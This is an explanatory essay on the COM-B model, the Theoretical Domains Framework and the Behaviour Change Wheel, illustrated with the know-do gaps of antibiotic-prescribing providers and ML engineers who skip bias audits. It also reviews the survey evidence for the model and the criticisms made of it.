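# The Theoretical Domains Framework and the COM-B model: finding out why practitioners do not do what they know, and changing it

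## Why knowing is not doing, and three tools for finding the reason

The Theoretical Domains Framework (TDF), the COM-B model and the Behaviour Change Wheel (BCW) are tools from behavioural science for working out why people do not do something and what might lead them to do it. In the COM-B model, a person does something when they have the capability and the opportunity for it, and more motivation for it than for anything else at that moment. The TDF is a longer list of influences on behaviour, in 14 groups. The BCW links influences to the kinds of intervention that might change them. Psychologists and health researchers built all three largely because clinicians often do not follow recommendations that they know. Other researchers have since used the tools with software developers and data scientists, who can also know a safety technique and not use it. A safety technique here is any practice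 that should make a machine-learning system safer or fairer, such as a bias audit or adversarial testing before release.

### Antibiotics in India, fairness checks in a data science team

Health care providers in India often give antibiotics to children with viral diarrhoea, which antibiotics cannot cure. In *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this comes from ignorance. According to CIDRAP's *Study highlights gaps between antibiotic knowledge, appropriate prescribing*, they gave 2,282 private providers a written case (a vignette) of a child with viral diarrhoea and no sign of bacterial infection. The providers ranged from qualified doctors to pharmacists and rural practitioners with little training. Paid actors also visited them, without revealing who they were, and described the same child. Half of the providers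 chose antibiotics for the written case. Of the half who correctly chose no antibiotics, 62% still prescribed them to the actor.

Overall, 70% of providers prescribed antibiotics to the actors. Wagner and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge among all providers would lower that figure by only 6 percentage points, whereas getting providers to act on what they already know would lower it by 30. Half of the providers knew the right answer, but 62% of them prescribed antibiotics anyway, which accounts for roughly 31 of the 70 points. The other half must have prescribed antibiotics about 78% of the time to bring the total to 70%. If teaching made them behave like the first half, most of them would still prescribe antibiotics.

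In machine learning, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed something similar at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to take up responsible AI (RAI), which covers work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. They sat in on about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions between April and November 2023, and also interviewed staff. The organisation's governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, prepared training modules and coached the data scientists. One data scientist filling in a system design template traced the data sources, which helped with her immediate task, but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory. Another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

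The parallel with the Indian providers is not exact. Nahar and colleagues did not test what the data scientists knew, and some of the data scientists may not have absorbed the training. The study also covered a single organisation, which allowed no recordings, so the evidence is the researchers' own notes. Still, the data scientists had plenty of guidance, but they seem to have had no sense that the skipped sections mattered to the work in hand. When asked about possible concerns, one replied immediately that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

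Two papers suggest that the pattern is wider. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies. They conclude that awareness of responsible AI has grown since the earliest studies, from 2019, but that people who value it in principle do not always prioritise it in daily work. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) reports a survey in which practitioners implemented fewer principles than they valued, and no project addressed all four of the principles in question.

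### When ignorance is not the cause

Health researchers call the difference between what practitioners know and what they do the know-do gap. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, a study of rural China, explains that measuring the gap helps policy makers judge whether teaching is likely to improve care. Teaching can help doctors who fail both a written case and a real one, but it can do much less for those who pass the written case and fail the real one.

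The gap between what practitioners know and what they do can be very large. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* found that village and township doctors managed 81% of written tuberculosis cases correctly. When actors presented as patients, the figure was 45 points lower, or about 36%. In the written cases, the doctors were more likely to order chest radiographs and sputum tests and to refer the patient. Doctors know a written case is a test and probably try harder than usual, so the 81% may overstate their everyday competence. That hardly matters here, because the written cases show what the doctors are able to do.

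Correlations provide weaker evidence. *Knowledge, Attitudes and Dispensing Practices Regarding Antimicrobial Resistance and Stewardship* reports a correlation of 0.15 between knowledge and practice among pharmacists in Oman, which means that a little over 2% of the variation in practice is associated with variation in knowledge. The paper attributes practice largely to workflow, dispensing protocols and institutional norms. That is plausible, but a low correlation cannot establish it, because crude measures of knowledge or practice would also produce one.

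*Printed educational messages fail to increase use of thiazides as first-line medication* reports a randomised trial of the usual remedy in Ontario. Researchers wanted primary care providers to use thiazides, a class of blood-pressure drug, as the first choice for hypertension. A free newsletter that went to nearly 15,000 providers carried the message in a two-page article and on a postcard-sized card, stapled to the front page, with a short instruction. Health psychologists helped to write one of the card's two versions, using an established theory of behaviour. Neither the article nor either version of the card increased thiazide prescribing. A trial like this shows that a remedy failed, but not what the prescribers would have needed instead.

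Wagner and colleagues answered that question for the Indian providers by varying the possible reasons one at a time. According to Duke University's summary, inappropriate antibiotic use fell by 17 percentage points on average when actors said they would prefer oral rehydration salts, the standard treatment for childhood diarrhoea. Removing the provider's profit on the sale had no meaningful effect, and neither did supplying the salts. Providers were prescribing what they thought parents wanted, but they were mistaken. In a separate choice experiment, 1,189 caregivers did not prefer providers who give antibiotics. The providers therefore lacked information about parents' preferences, which a lecture on viruses would not have supplied.

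The reason can also differ between kinds of provider who treat the same illness, such as pharmacists and doctors. Wagner (2024), in *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?*, reports related experiments on why Indian providers give too few rehydration salts. The belief that patients do not want the salts accounted for 42% of the shortfall, lack of stock for 6% and financial incentives for 5%, which leaves nearly half unexplained. Removing the financial incentive made no difference on average but increased use of the salts at pharmacies.

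Few designers of interventions have evidence of this quality, and many do not look for a reason at all. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011), which introduced COM-B and the BCW, illustrates the usual approach with the example of excessive antibiotic prescribing. Someone decides to educate prescribers, reward good prescribing or penalise bad prescribing, and then works out the details. The decision is often based on common sense, with no formal analysis of the behaviour. *Designing theoretically-informed implementation interventions* calls the result an "off-the-shelf" intervention, which people choose because others have used it before or because it looks feasible. Even if it works, designers learn little that would apply in another setting.

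### The working vocabulary

Analysis with these tools starts with a target behaviour, an observable action that someone wants to see more or less often. Atkins, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to using the Theoretical Domains Framework of behaviour change*, advise stating who should do what differently, when, where, how and with whom. "Managing diabetes according to guidelines" is too loose, but a doctor could explain what gets in the way of "general practitioners measure the blood glucose of their patients with diabetes every six months". In machine learning, the similarly loose "the team takes fairness seriously" could be replaced with "the engineer who trained the model runs the bias audit before each release".

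A barrier is anything that makes the target behaviour less likely, and an enabler is anything that makes it more likely. This sense of "barrier" is wider than the everyday one, which suggests an external obstacle such as a missing tool or a full calendar. For example, the Indian providers' mistaken idea about parents is a barrier, and a parent who asks for rehydration salts is an enabler.

Michie and colleagues define behaviour change interventions as "coordinated sets of activities designed to change specified behaviour patterns". A training course, a fine and a prompt on a doctor's screen all fit this definition.

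The TDF groups related constructs into domains. A construct is a concept that forms part of a theory. One example is self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. Psychological theories also include similar constructs, such as self-confidence and perceived competence. The TDF puts these three, with several others, into a domain called "beliefs about capabilities", so a hospital manager does not have to choose between them.

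### Who made the tools, and how they fit together

The TDF came first, in 2005, to address the overlap between theories. Health researchers who wanted to draw on psychology faced dozens of theories with no good basis for choosing among them, and most used none. *Validation of the theoretical domains framework for use in behaviour change* (Cane, O'Connor and Michie, 2012) cites a review of 235 studies of how clinical guidelines reach practice, only 22.5% of which had used theories of behaviour change. According to the same paper, 18 psychological theorists, working with 16 health service researchers and 30 health psychologists, identified 33 theories and 128 constructs and condensed them into 12 domains, with sample interview questions for each. They intended the framework for people outside psychology who had to find out why a recommendation was not reaching patients.

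The original group had checked its own list, so in 2012 Cane and colleagues tested it with 37 people who knew theories of behaviour change but had not seen the framework. These people sorted the constructs into groups, which led to the present version with 14 domains. Atkins and colleagues consider the two versions similar enough that researchers may use either. By April 2017, more than 800 publications had cited the TDF, on subjects ranging from hand hygiene and blood transfusion to recycling.

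Atkins and colleagues also stress that the TDF is a framework, not a theory. A theory of behaviour states how one thing affects another, for example that stronger intentions lead to more action, and an experiment could prove it wrong. The TDF only lists places to look for a cause, so no experiment can refute it, though an investigator can find it incomplete or awkward to use.

Michie and colleagues introduced COM-B and the BCW together in a 2011 paper for a different audience, people who design interventions and plan policy. They found 19 existing schemes for classifying interventions, none of which covered every type of intervention that appeared in the others. Few had any explicit link to a model of behaviour. The BCW, their replacement for these schemes, has COM-B at the hub, surrounded by a ring of nine intervention functions (ways an intervention can work, such as education or coercion)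 and an outer ring of seven policy categories. COM-B puts the behaviour itself at the centre. The TDF already had a domain for the nature of the behaviour, but Michie and colleagues thought researchers had left it underdeveloped.

People therefore use the tools in a different order from the one in which they appeared. Michie (2014), in slides on designing interventions, tells designers to begin with a "behavioural diagnosis" and presents the TDF as an elaboration of COM-B, although the TDF is six years older. An investigator can first use COM-B to sort the barriers roughly, then use the TDF to identify the specific influence within capability, opportunity or motivation. The BCW then shows which types of intervention could act on that influence. Atkins and colleagues point out that a designer can also go straight from a TDF domain to specific techniques for changing behaviour.

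Michie and colleagues illustrate the approach with general practitioners who could advise their patients to stop smoking and often do not. An earlier study had found that doctors' worry about harming the relationship with the patient accounted for significant variation in how often they gave the advice. Michie and colleagues look beyond that worry and ask what the behaviour needs in order to happen. Any doctor has the capability to give the advice, and on reflection most doctors are in favour of giving it. But giving it brings no emotional reward, nothing in the consultation cues it, and time is short. In the TDF, the missing reward would come under "reinforcement" and the lack of time under "environmental context and resources". In the BCW, one way to supply a cue is to change the doctor's surroundings, and the paper gives the example of an on-screen prompt to ask about smoking. The case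 is an illustration and did not come from a trial. Michie and colleagues wrote that the most important test of the BCW would be whether it makes choosing a suitable intervention more efficient.

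## The COM-B model: capability, opportunity and motivation

### Where the three conditions came from

Michie and colleagues started from motivation, which they defined as the brain processes that energise and direct behaviour. This definition is wider than the everyday one because it includes habits, emotions and basic drives as well as conscious choice. They then looked for the fewest additional factors needed to determine whether a sufficiently motivated person acts.

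Michie and colleagues drew on two sources for COM-B. The first was a 1991 consensus meeting in the United States, where behavioural theorists agreed on three conditions for a voluntary action, each necessary and together sufficient: the person has the necessary skills, strongly intends to act, and faces no environmental obstacle that makes the action impossible. The second was US criminal law, which, according to Michie and colleagues, requires a prosecutor to show means, opportunity and motive. Michie and colleagues had more confidence in the list because two such different traditions had arrived at it. They added involuntary processes such as habit, to cover actions that nobody consciously decides on, and drew causal links between the parts.

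The legal parallel is looser than this suggests. US prosecutors do not usually have to prove a motive, and detectives use means, motive and opportunity mainly to pick out suspects. Several people can have all three when only one committed the crime. COM-B addresses this by treating motivation as a competition between possible actions. The psychologist David Marks pointed out in a 2024 review that Hughes had published a model of ability, motivation and opportunity almost identical to COM-B in 2007. The 2011 paper does not cite it.

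### The six components

Michie and colleagues divided each of the three conditions in two. The table below follows the fuller definitions in *Why Are There Different Versions of the COM-B Model Diagram?* (West and Michie, 2023), which come from the Behaviour Change Intervention Ontology, a catalogue of formal definitions for research on changing behaviour. The invented examples concern an engineer who should run a bias audit before each release.

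| Component | What it covers | How a lack of it might look |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capability | Strength, senses, bodily skill | A colour-blind engineer cannot read the audit tool's red and green charts |
| Psychological capability | Knowledge, understanding, reasoning, self-regulation | The engineer does not know which groups of users to compare |
| Physical opportunity | Time, and everything in the surroundings apart from people and organisations | The release schedule leaves no time for the audit |
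| Social opportunity | Other people and organisations, with their norms and support | Nobody else on the team runs audits or asks about them |
| Reflective motivation | Judgements, intentions, plans | The engineer thinks an audit is pointless for this model |
| Automatic motivation | Wants, needs, impulses and the checks on them | The engineer goes from the accuracy test to the release out of habit |

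The ontology also defines behaviour as activity that involves "co-ordinated contraction of striated muscles controlled by the brain". Under this definition, running the audit is a behaviour, but caring about fairness is not.

Michie and colleagues call all the components necessary for a behaviour except reflective motivation. The exception makes sense because habits need no plan. On this view, even a planned action needs automatic motivation, and *A Brief Introduction to the COM-B Model of Behaviour* (West and Michie, 2020) suggests a reason in its summary of PRIME theory, an account of motivation named after plans, responses, impulses, motives and evaluations. A plan affects behaviour only if the person remembers it at the right moment and still thinks the action worth doing. That judgement must then produce a feeling of wanting or needing to act, which must in turn produce an impulse. An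 engineer who decides on Monday to run the audit on Friday can fail at any of these steps. Habit and instinct can produce the impulse directly.

The claim that everything else is necessary is harder to take literally. Social support helps people to exercise, but many people exercise alone. The more cautious 2023 definitions describe capability and opportunity as anything that is necessary for a behaviour or makes it easier. This fits ordinary cases better, but it means that the lack of a component no longer always rules the behaviour out.

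### Arrows and gates

In the original diagram, arrows run from capability and opportunity to motivation, and double-headed arrows connect behaviour with all three. People who are good at something tend to want to do it more, and a prompt in the surroundings can trigger the wish to act. Behaviour can also change capability and motivation. Practising driving makes a person better at it and keener to do it, whereas eating reduces the desire to eat.

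Other diagrams appeared later, and West and Michie wrote the 2023 paper to explain the differences. One version adds an arrow from motivation to capability, because motivation can help or hinder capability. People remember to do what matters to them, but a footballer who badly wants to score a penalty may kick it worse because of the pressure. A further version adds an arrow from motivation to opportunity, since the same surroundings offer different opportunities to people who want different things. For example, people with an alcohol addiction notice cues to drink that others overlook. West and Michie mention that an arrow could also run from capability to opportunity, because a visual prompt is no opportunity for someone who cannot see.

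West and Michie recommend the simplest diagram that serves the purpose. Hopwood, reviewing their paper on Qeios, the open platform that published it, could not tell how single-headed arrows differed from double-headed ones. The paper's text describes influences in both directions, so a double-headed arrow presumably means two causal effects. Another reviewer, Meder (2023), wanted each arrow supported by studies, with some indication of each effect's strength. West and Michie mostly give everyday examples, which show that an effect can occur but not how often it matters.

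One of the later diagrams changes the logic of the model. The arrows from capability and opportunity no longer point at behaviour, but at the arrow that runs from motivation to behaviour. Suppose instead that the three simply added up:

behaviour = a × capability + b × opportunity + c × motivation

Enough motivation could then make up for a complete lack of opportunity. West and Michie reject this. In their 2020 introduction they compare capability and opportunity to "logic gates", both of which must be open before motivation can produce the behaviour. For one person at one moment, the rule is therefore:

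the behaviour occurs if capability = 1, opportunity = 1, and motivation for it exceeds motivation for every alternative

The new arrows have caused some confusion. *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations* describes capability and opportunity as supporting motivation, with no direct relation to behaviour. But a closed gate stops the behaviour however strong the motivation is. Howlett (2023), another reviewer, argued for keeping direct effects, giving the example that being unable to swim or cycle limits people's activity whatever their motivation. The gates already account for that example, but they would not account for better skills leading to more swimming among people who still had no wish to swim.

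Across many people, or over time, capability and opportunity become matters of degree, because each is present more or less often. Suppose a company makes 100 releases. The responsible engineer knows how to run the audit in 90 of them, has the time and tools in 50, and would rather run it than do anything else in 40. If these conditions are independent, all three hold in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of releases. Training everyone would raise the number of audits from 18 to 20, while providing time and tools for every release would raise it to 36.

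In practice the conditions are not independent, if only because capability and opportunity affect motivation in the model. For populations, West and Michie suggest using averages, such as the average capability, opportunity and motivation to wear a face covering in shops during one month of a pandemic. Averages can mislead when the same person needs both capability and opportunity. If half the engineers know how to run the audit but have no time, and the other half have time but do not know how, both averages are 50% and nobody can run it.

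### Doctors who do not advise smokers to quit

The 2011 paper's example of general practitioners (GPs) giving smoking advice shows how the components are used in a diagnosis. GPs have the capability and reflective motivation to give the advice. They lack a reward and a cue, which are gaps in automatic motivation, and they are short of time, which is a gap in physical opportunity. Michie and colleagues add that doctors face no punishment for leaving the advice out, and that social opportunity is "somewhat limited". A designer should consider every way of making the advice more frequent and watch for side effects elsewhere in the system. For instance, an on-screen prompt could take up time in the consultation.

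Michie and colleagues contrast this with intervention mapping, an established method for designing interventions. By their account, a designer using that method asks which factors explain why some doctors give the advice more often than others. Doctors' worry about the relationship with the patient explains some of the difference, so the designer targets it if it seems changeable. A designer using COM-B instead asks what has to be in place for doctors to give the advice at all.

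The answers can differ because a factor that is the same for everyone cannot explain differences between people. If no GP in a study has an on-screen prompt, prompts will not correlate with advice, however much they would help. Similarly, if no engineer at a company has time for bias audits, a survey there might find that the few audits come from people who care unusually strongly about fairness. A manager could then conclude that the others need persuading, when an extra day before each release would do more.

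Asking about conditions is also fallible, because somebody has to judge whether each one is in place. The conclusion that GPs do not lack capability is one such judgement. It is easy to know that smokers should quit, but raising the subject without giving offence takes skill, and doctors who lack that skill might well worry about the relationship. If so, the correlation that Michie and colleagues play down would be evidence of a gap in capability. Experiments can sometimes settle such questions. Wagner's group, for example, tested one possible cause directly by sending actors who stated a preference for rehydration salts.

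### Do the components predict behaviour?

Most tests of COM-B use surveys. Researchers choose questions to represent capability, opportunity and motivation, and calculate how well the answers predict what people report doing. Willmott, Pang and Rundle-Thiele (2021), in *Capability, opportunity, and motivation*, ran two online surveys of Australians aged 18 to 35, one on physical activity (582 usable responses) and one on eating (455). About 80% of the respondents were women, and more than half were full-time students. The surveys used existing questionnaires on topics such as habits, social support and intentions, with 137 questions in the activity survey and 120 in the eating survey. Respondents reported either their activity over the previous seven days or how often they ate various foods, from which the researchers calculated a diet score between 0 and 120.

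The model explained 31% of the variation in activity and 23% of the variation in diet. In both cases, Willmott and colleagues removed the direct paths from capability and opportunity to behaviour, leaving only effects that ran through motivation. COM-B did about as well as the theories they compare it with. The theory of planned behaviour, an older theory that predicts behaviour from intentions and the attitudes behind them, explained 14 to 24%, and several theories applied to teenagers' physical activity explained 24 to 35%. The 31% is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 0.71 for the path from motivation to activity, because a single predictor of that strength would explain about 50%.

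A bigger problem is that capability and motivation were hardly distinguishable in the surveys. The two correlated at 0.97 for activity and 0.94 for eating. By Willmott and colleagues' rule, two components are distinct if each shares more variation with its own measures than with the other component. For activity, capability shared 80% of its variation with its measures and 94% with motivation. When components are this close, researchers cannot tell from the data whether capability also affects behaviour directly, so the missing paths are little evidence for or against the model. The choice of measures probably contributed, because habits were the strongest indicator of capability in both surveys, yet COM-B treats habit as automatic motivation.

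Howlett, Schulz and colleagues, in *A prospective study exploring the construct and predictive validity of the COM-B*, used a better design in one respect, because 186 healthy adults answered the questions first and reported their physical activity a week later. The components explained 50% of the variation in activity. However, habits were again the main indicator of capability, and people who exercise habitually can be expected to exercise the following week. According to Willmott and colleagues, the same group found no direct link between motivation and time spent sitting. The paths that researchers find seem to depend on the behaviour, and perhaps on which component they assign habit to.

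The highest figure comes from *Assessing the relationships between capability, opportunity, and motivation in influencing self-isolation behaviour* (Oyedele, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which explained 77% of the variation in whether people in the UK isolated themselves between March and May 2020. The researchers reused a national survey designed for other purposes and kept 1,656 complete responses out of 11,213. Nearly all the predictive power came from opportunity, measured mainly by whether someone else in the household had recently isolated. But the guidance at the time asked people to isolate if someone they lived with had symptoms. The question therefore identified many of the people the guidance applied to, so the result is weak evidence that seeing others isolate encourages people to do it.

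The other measures in that study were poor too. Capability combined loneliness with two questions about having enough information. Motivation combined general health, existing illness and worry about the virus, so it did not measure whether people wanted to isolate. The three components had reliability scores between 0.27 and 0.47, when researchers usually look for at least 0.7. Oyedele and colleagues call their results indicative, but even that seems too strong for the 77%.

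Surveys of this kind also measure perceived rather than objective capability. *Exploratory Analysis of the Digital Health Gender Paradox*, a study of who adopts digital health technology, gives this caution about its own scores. The written cases that Wagner's group gave to Indian providers came closer to measuring objective capability, because the providers had to choose the treatment themselves.

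None of these three studies tested whether capability and opportunity act as gates, so that motivation leads to behaviour when both are present but not when either is missing. Some studies come closer by testing whether a third factor strengthens or weakens the link between intention and exercise. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (2022) gathers these studies and sorts the factors under COM-B. However, intention is only one part of motivation as the model defines it.

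### Is wanting missing?

Marks (2020) made the sharpest attack on the model in *The COM-B System of Behaviour Change*, published on Qeios in October. He argued that COM-B omits wanting and therefore fails for basic choices such as smoking, drinking and wearing a face mask in a pandemic. He also doubted that a test for criminal guilt suits everyday choices.

Marks's main example is a bank robbery, and he does not work through smoking, drinking or masks in detail. Joe Blow is strong and has the tools for breaking in. He knows of a back door where a friend will leave the alarm off, and he is deep in debt. Marks counts these facts as capability, opportunity and motivation. Joe still does not rob the bank, because it would be wrong, he might go to prison, and it would upset his partner. His twin, who is in the same position but has none of these scruples, robs it. Marks concludes that the twins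 differ in what they want, and proposes a revised model, COMA-B, which adds a component called "aspires to". In this model, capability and opportunity enable behaviour, but only wanting causes it.

The example works only if motivation means need, which is how Marks translates it. Michie and colleagues had defined motivation to include emotions and conscious decisions. Joe's scruples and his fear of prison are reasons not to act, so under their definition he is more motivated to stay at home than to rob the bank, and COM-B gives the right answer. Marks also writes at one point that motivation includes both needs and wants. He seems unsure what need contributes. In a version on his blog, he lists needing to do something as one of four necessary conditions, but in the Qeios article he treats it as neither necessary nor sufficient.

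The same explanation applies to smoking. A smoker may decide in the morning that she should quit, then at lunch want a cigarette more than anything else. In COM-B terms, her automatic motivation has outweighed her reflective motivation. Likewise, someone who has a mask and thinks masks are sensible may still dislike wearing one more than he values the protection.

West and Michie do not seem to have answered Marks directly, but they had already addressed his main point in April 2020, six months before his article. In their introduction, they treat wants and needs as central to all goal-directed behaviour and say that people always pursue what they most want or need at that moment. Marks discusses that paper but wrongly says it leaves out wants. His distinction between causing and enabling is sounder, but it is close to what West and Michie meant by gates. His claim that none of the arrows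 works in both directions is unconvincing, because practice clearly improves skill.

### Can the model be wrong?

The broad definition that answers Marks also makes COM-B hard to test. Suppose an engineer has the skill, time and tools for a bias audit, as well as her team's support. She says she wants to run the audit but does not run it. A defender of COM-B can always reply that something else motivated her more at that moment. Unless someone measures motivation separately from the behaviour, no result could count against the model.

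Gotts (2023), a reviewer who had used COM-B himself, gave the similar example of a person who follows a familiar route out of habit even though it leads away from where they want to go. He asked whether behaviour like this needs motivation at all. COM-B can explain it by counting the habit as automatic motivation, but then "motivation" comes close to meaning whatever produced the action.

Other reviewers of the 2023 paper raised the same problem. Meder thought that the most elaborate diagram risked "explaining everything and nothing", and asked how anyone could test one version against another. Marks objected in 2024 that West and Michie had not specified any of the four versions precisely enough to test. Howlett, who led the physical activity study, was unlikely to be hostile, since he was working one day a week at the centre for behaviour change at University College London, the COM-B authors'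 university. He also asked for a "testable (and falsifiable)" version, and added that the place of habit was unclear.

The model's central claim is that people do what they can do and most want to do. The critics are right that this is close to true by definition, and West and Michie themselves present it as an observation. Surveys that explain 31% or 50% of the variation neither confirm nor refute the claim, because a poor result could always be due to the questions.

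A diagnosis made with the model can be wrong, though. If engineers skip the audit because they have no time, they should run more audits when they get more time, and a manager can test that. In India, if providers prescribed antibiotics for profit, they should have prescribed fewer when Wagner's group removed the profit, but that prediction failed. COM-B had no part in that result, but it would have listed both profit and parents' wishes as things to check.

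### COM-B 2.0

West, Flanagan and Michie previewed a more measurable version of the model in *A preview of COM-B 2.0* (2025), presented at a Public Health Wales conference in November 2025. They expected to publish it early in 2026 and planned a second edition of their book on the Behaviour Change Wheel for the same year. Neither seems to have come out by early December 2026. In April, Public Health Network Cymru's reference page *Behaviour change wheel* (2026) still carried the description of the first edition, from 2014. For now, the conference slides are the best guide to what will change.

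The most practical change is that COM-B 2.0 gives users more to check by breaking the six components into 26 variables, not counting a duplicate on the slides. Psychological capability, for example, covers awareness of the behaviour, understanding of what it involves and the reasons for it, interpersonal skills, cognitive skills such as remembering, and mental strength. Physical opportunity covers reminders, money, equipment, access to suitable spaces, and time. Habit comes under automatic motivation, which answers Howlett's question. West and colleagues also link the components to the Behaviour Change Intervention Ontology, so researchers can check what each term includes. They say people who used the model to design interventions needed this detail, and they plan to try out the new variables in workshops with researchers and practitioners.

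The boundary between capability and reflective motivation remains unsettled. The new list places confidence in being able to do something under reflective motivation, but the slides' own worked example counts smokers' confidence that they can quit as capability. The Australian surveys could not separate the two either.

The other major change is a formal split between individual and population versions of the model. For an individual at one moment, the gates still apply. For a population, each component becomes a variable with an average and a spread, and mathematical functions connect the variables. The example is the share of adult smokers in England who try to quit in a given month. Researchers would measure smokers' understanding and confidence, their desire and intention to stop, and their exposure to anti-smoking messages and access to support. They would then estimate the functions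 with regression, a statistical method for estimating how much one variable changes with another. In this version, capability and opportunity affect quit attempts both directly and through motivation, which restores the direct paths that Howlett wanted.

These functions would make the population version much easier to test, because a regression fitted to one year's data can fail to predict the next. They also bring back the kind of evidence the 2011 paper warned about, because regression relies on factors that vary together. An ordinary regression adds up the effects of these factors, so anyone who wants to keep the gates has to include terms for how the components combine. Regression also can't estimate the effect of something no smoker in the data has had, such as a new kind of support, just as a survey of GPs without on-screen prompts couldn't show what a prompt would do.

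## The 14 domains of the Theoretical Domains Framework

A manager using COM-B might conclude that engineers skip the bias audit because they lack reflective motivation. The engineers may think the audit is useless, doubt that they could do it properly, or see it as somebody else's job. These reasons call for different responses, and the TDF puts them in separate domains.

### How 33 theories became 12 domains

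Psychologists and health service researchers developed the first version over five meetings between May 2003 and July 2004. *Making psychological theory useful for implementing evidence based practice* (2005) reports that the 18 psychologists in the theory group began by brainstorming a list of theories. They grouped these into theories of motivation, for people who have not yet formed an intention, theories of action, for people who are already motivated, and theories of organisations. The list has 33 entries, but this is a rough count because goal theory appears under all three headings and one entry combines the theory of planned behaviour with three related theories.

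Each psychologist then picked the theories and constructs that seemed most relevant. Two subgroups sorted these into domains separately, and the whole group merged the results. The organisers had asked for five to nine domains, because people find it hard to remember more than that. The merged list had nine, plus "other", with knowledge and skills still in a single domain. A construct stayed in a domain if at least half of the group put it there, a threshold the paper calls arbitrary. When the psychologists reviewed the list, they found it had no domain for cognitive processes such as memory, so they added one.

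The health service researchers judged whether the domains would be useful in practice. After that discussion, a proposed domain for beliefs about guidelines became part of a wider one, "social/professional role and identity". As a further check, 30 other health psychologists received only the domain names and listed the theories and constructs they would expect under each. Their answers were close to the original lists.

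Eight of the resulting 12 domains remain in the current version with little change. The other four were "beliefs about capabilities", "beliefs about consequences", "motivation and goals" and "nature of the behaviours".

The evidence for this first version is agreement among experts, most of them British health psychologists. The 2005 paper cites the version's overlap with the 1991 American consensus, which COM-B also drew on, as further support, on the grounds that the two groups worked independently. However, the British group compared its domains with the American list while refining them, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems.

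A pilot interview with a midwife shows what the domains were for. Her unit was trying to reduce routine use of the cardiotocograph, a machine that records a baby's heartbeat during labour. Experienced midwives believed that leaving it off was dangerous, which comes under "beliefs about consequences". They also used it automatically, because its presence in the delivery room prompted them. The group classed this under "memory, attention and decision processes" and suggested both changing the belief and moving the machine out of the room. Another interviewer might have classed the machine under "environmental context and resources", but would probably still have suggested moving it.

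### What each domain covers

The table below simplifies the definitions that Cane and colleagues gave in 2012. The remarks are invented examples of what engineers who should run a bias audit before each release might say.

| Domain | Plain definition | COM-B component | Remark that belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Awareness of something, including how to do it | Psychological capability | "I didn't know we had an audit tool." |
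| Skills | Ability gained through practice | Psychological and physical capability | "I keep making mistakes when I split the test data by user group." |
| Memory, attention and decision processes | Remembering, concentrating and choosing between options | Psychological capability | "By release day I'm juggling so much that I forget the audit." |
| Behavioural regulation | Managing one's own actions, for example by keeping track of them | Psychological capability | "I don't keep any record of which releases I've audited." |
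| Social influences | Effects of other people on what someone thinks, feels or does | Social opportunity | "Everyone else on the team ships without one." |
| Environmental context and resources | Circumstances such as time, equipment and the workplace | Physical opportunity | "The audit needs a server for a whole day, and there's never one free." |
| Social/professional role and identity | What someone regards as their job and as typical of people like them | Reflective and automatic motivation | "I build models. Fairness is for the policy people." |
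| Beliefs about capabilities | How well someone thinks they can do it | Reflective motivation | "I doubt I could interpret the results." |
| Optimism | General confidence that things will turn out well | Reflective and automatic motivation | "These things usually sort themselves out." |
| Beliefs about consequences | What someone expects to happen if they do it | Reflective motivation | "An audit wouldn't find anything in this model." |
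| Intentions | A decision to do it or not | Reflective motivation | "I'm not going to run it this time." |
| Goals | Results that someone wants, and their order of priority | Reflective motivation | "What I want this quarter is a faster model." |
| Reinforcement | Rewards and penalties that make the action more or less likely | Automatic motivation | "Last time I ran one, I got told off for the delay." |
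| Emotion | Feelings such as fear, stress or low mood | Automatic motivation | "I feel sick every time I open that report." |

Three experts independently matched the domains to the COM-B components and agreed in every case. Eight of the 14 domains fall under motivation, four under capability and two under opportunity. As Atkins and colleagues note, the TDF therefore adds the most detail to psychological capability and reflective motivation. It adds much less to physical opportunity, where a full release schedule, a shortage of servers and a badly designed audit tool all fall under one domain.

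The experts agreed on the match, but some questions remain. "Environmental context and resources" includes organisational culture, but the later COM-B definitions place organisations under social opportunity. A bigger problem is that the 2012 version lacks the 2005 construct "routine/automatic/habit". It has only "breaking habit", which falls under behavioural regulation and therefore under psychological capability, whereas COM-B treats habit as automatic motivation. This may help explain why the surveys of physical activity used habit to measure capability. It also means that no domain obviously covers the behaviour of an engineer who goes from the accuracy test to the release out of habit.

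### Domains that are easy to confuse

Skills are what people can do, and beliefs about capabilities are what they think they can do. One engineer may run good audits but doubt every result, while another confidently misreads the charts. Practice would help the second engineer, but the first mainly needs to find out that her audits are sound. Asking the engineers how well they can run an audit would reveal only their beliefs about their capabilities.

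The wording of a question can also blur the distinction. Huijg, Gebhardt and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminant content validity of a theoretical domains framework questionnaire*, asked 19 academics to match draft questionnaire items to the 14 domains. The academics matched "I have the skills to" with skills, as intended. But nine of them also matched "I have the proficiency to" with beliefs about capabilities, although the two phrases mean almost the same. They were probably responding partly to the word "skills" itself. The academics also matched "I am aware of how to" with knowledge, but spread "I know how to" across knowledge, skills and two other domains.

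A goal is an end state a person wants to reach, such as a model that works equally well for men and women, while an intention is a decision to act, such as a decision to audit the model on Thursday. An engineer can have this goal but not intend to run the audit because she thinks better training data will make it unnecessary. Another engineer might not share the goal but intend to run the audit because her manager told her to.

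The constructs that Cane and colleagues list under each domain make this harder to apply. Implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "when the accuracy test finishes, I will start the audit", come under goals rather than intentions. Action planning comes under both goals and behavioural regulation. *Understanding effects in reviews of implementation interventions using the Theoretical Domains Framework* reports that its coders sometimes struggled to separate intentions from goals.

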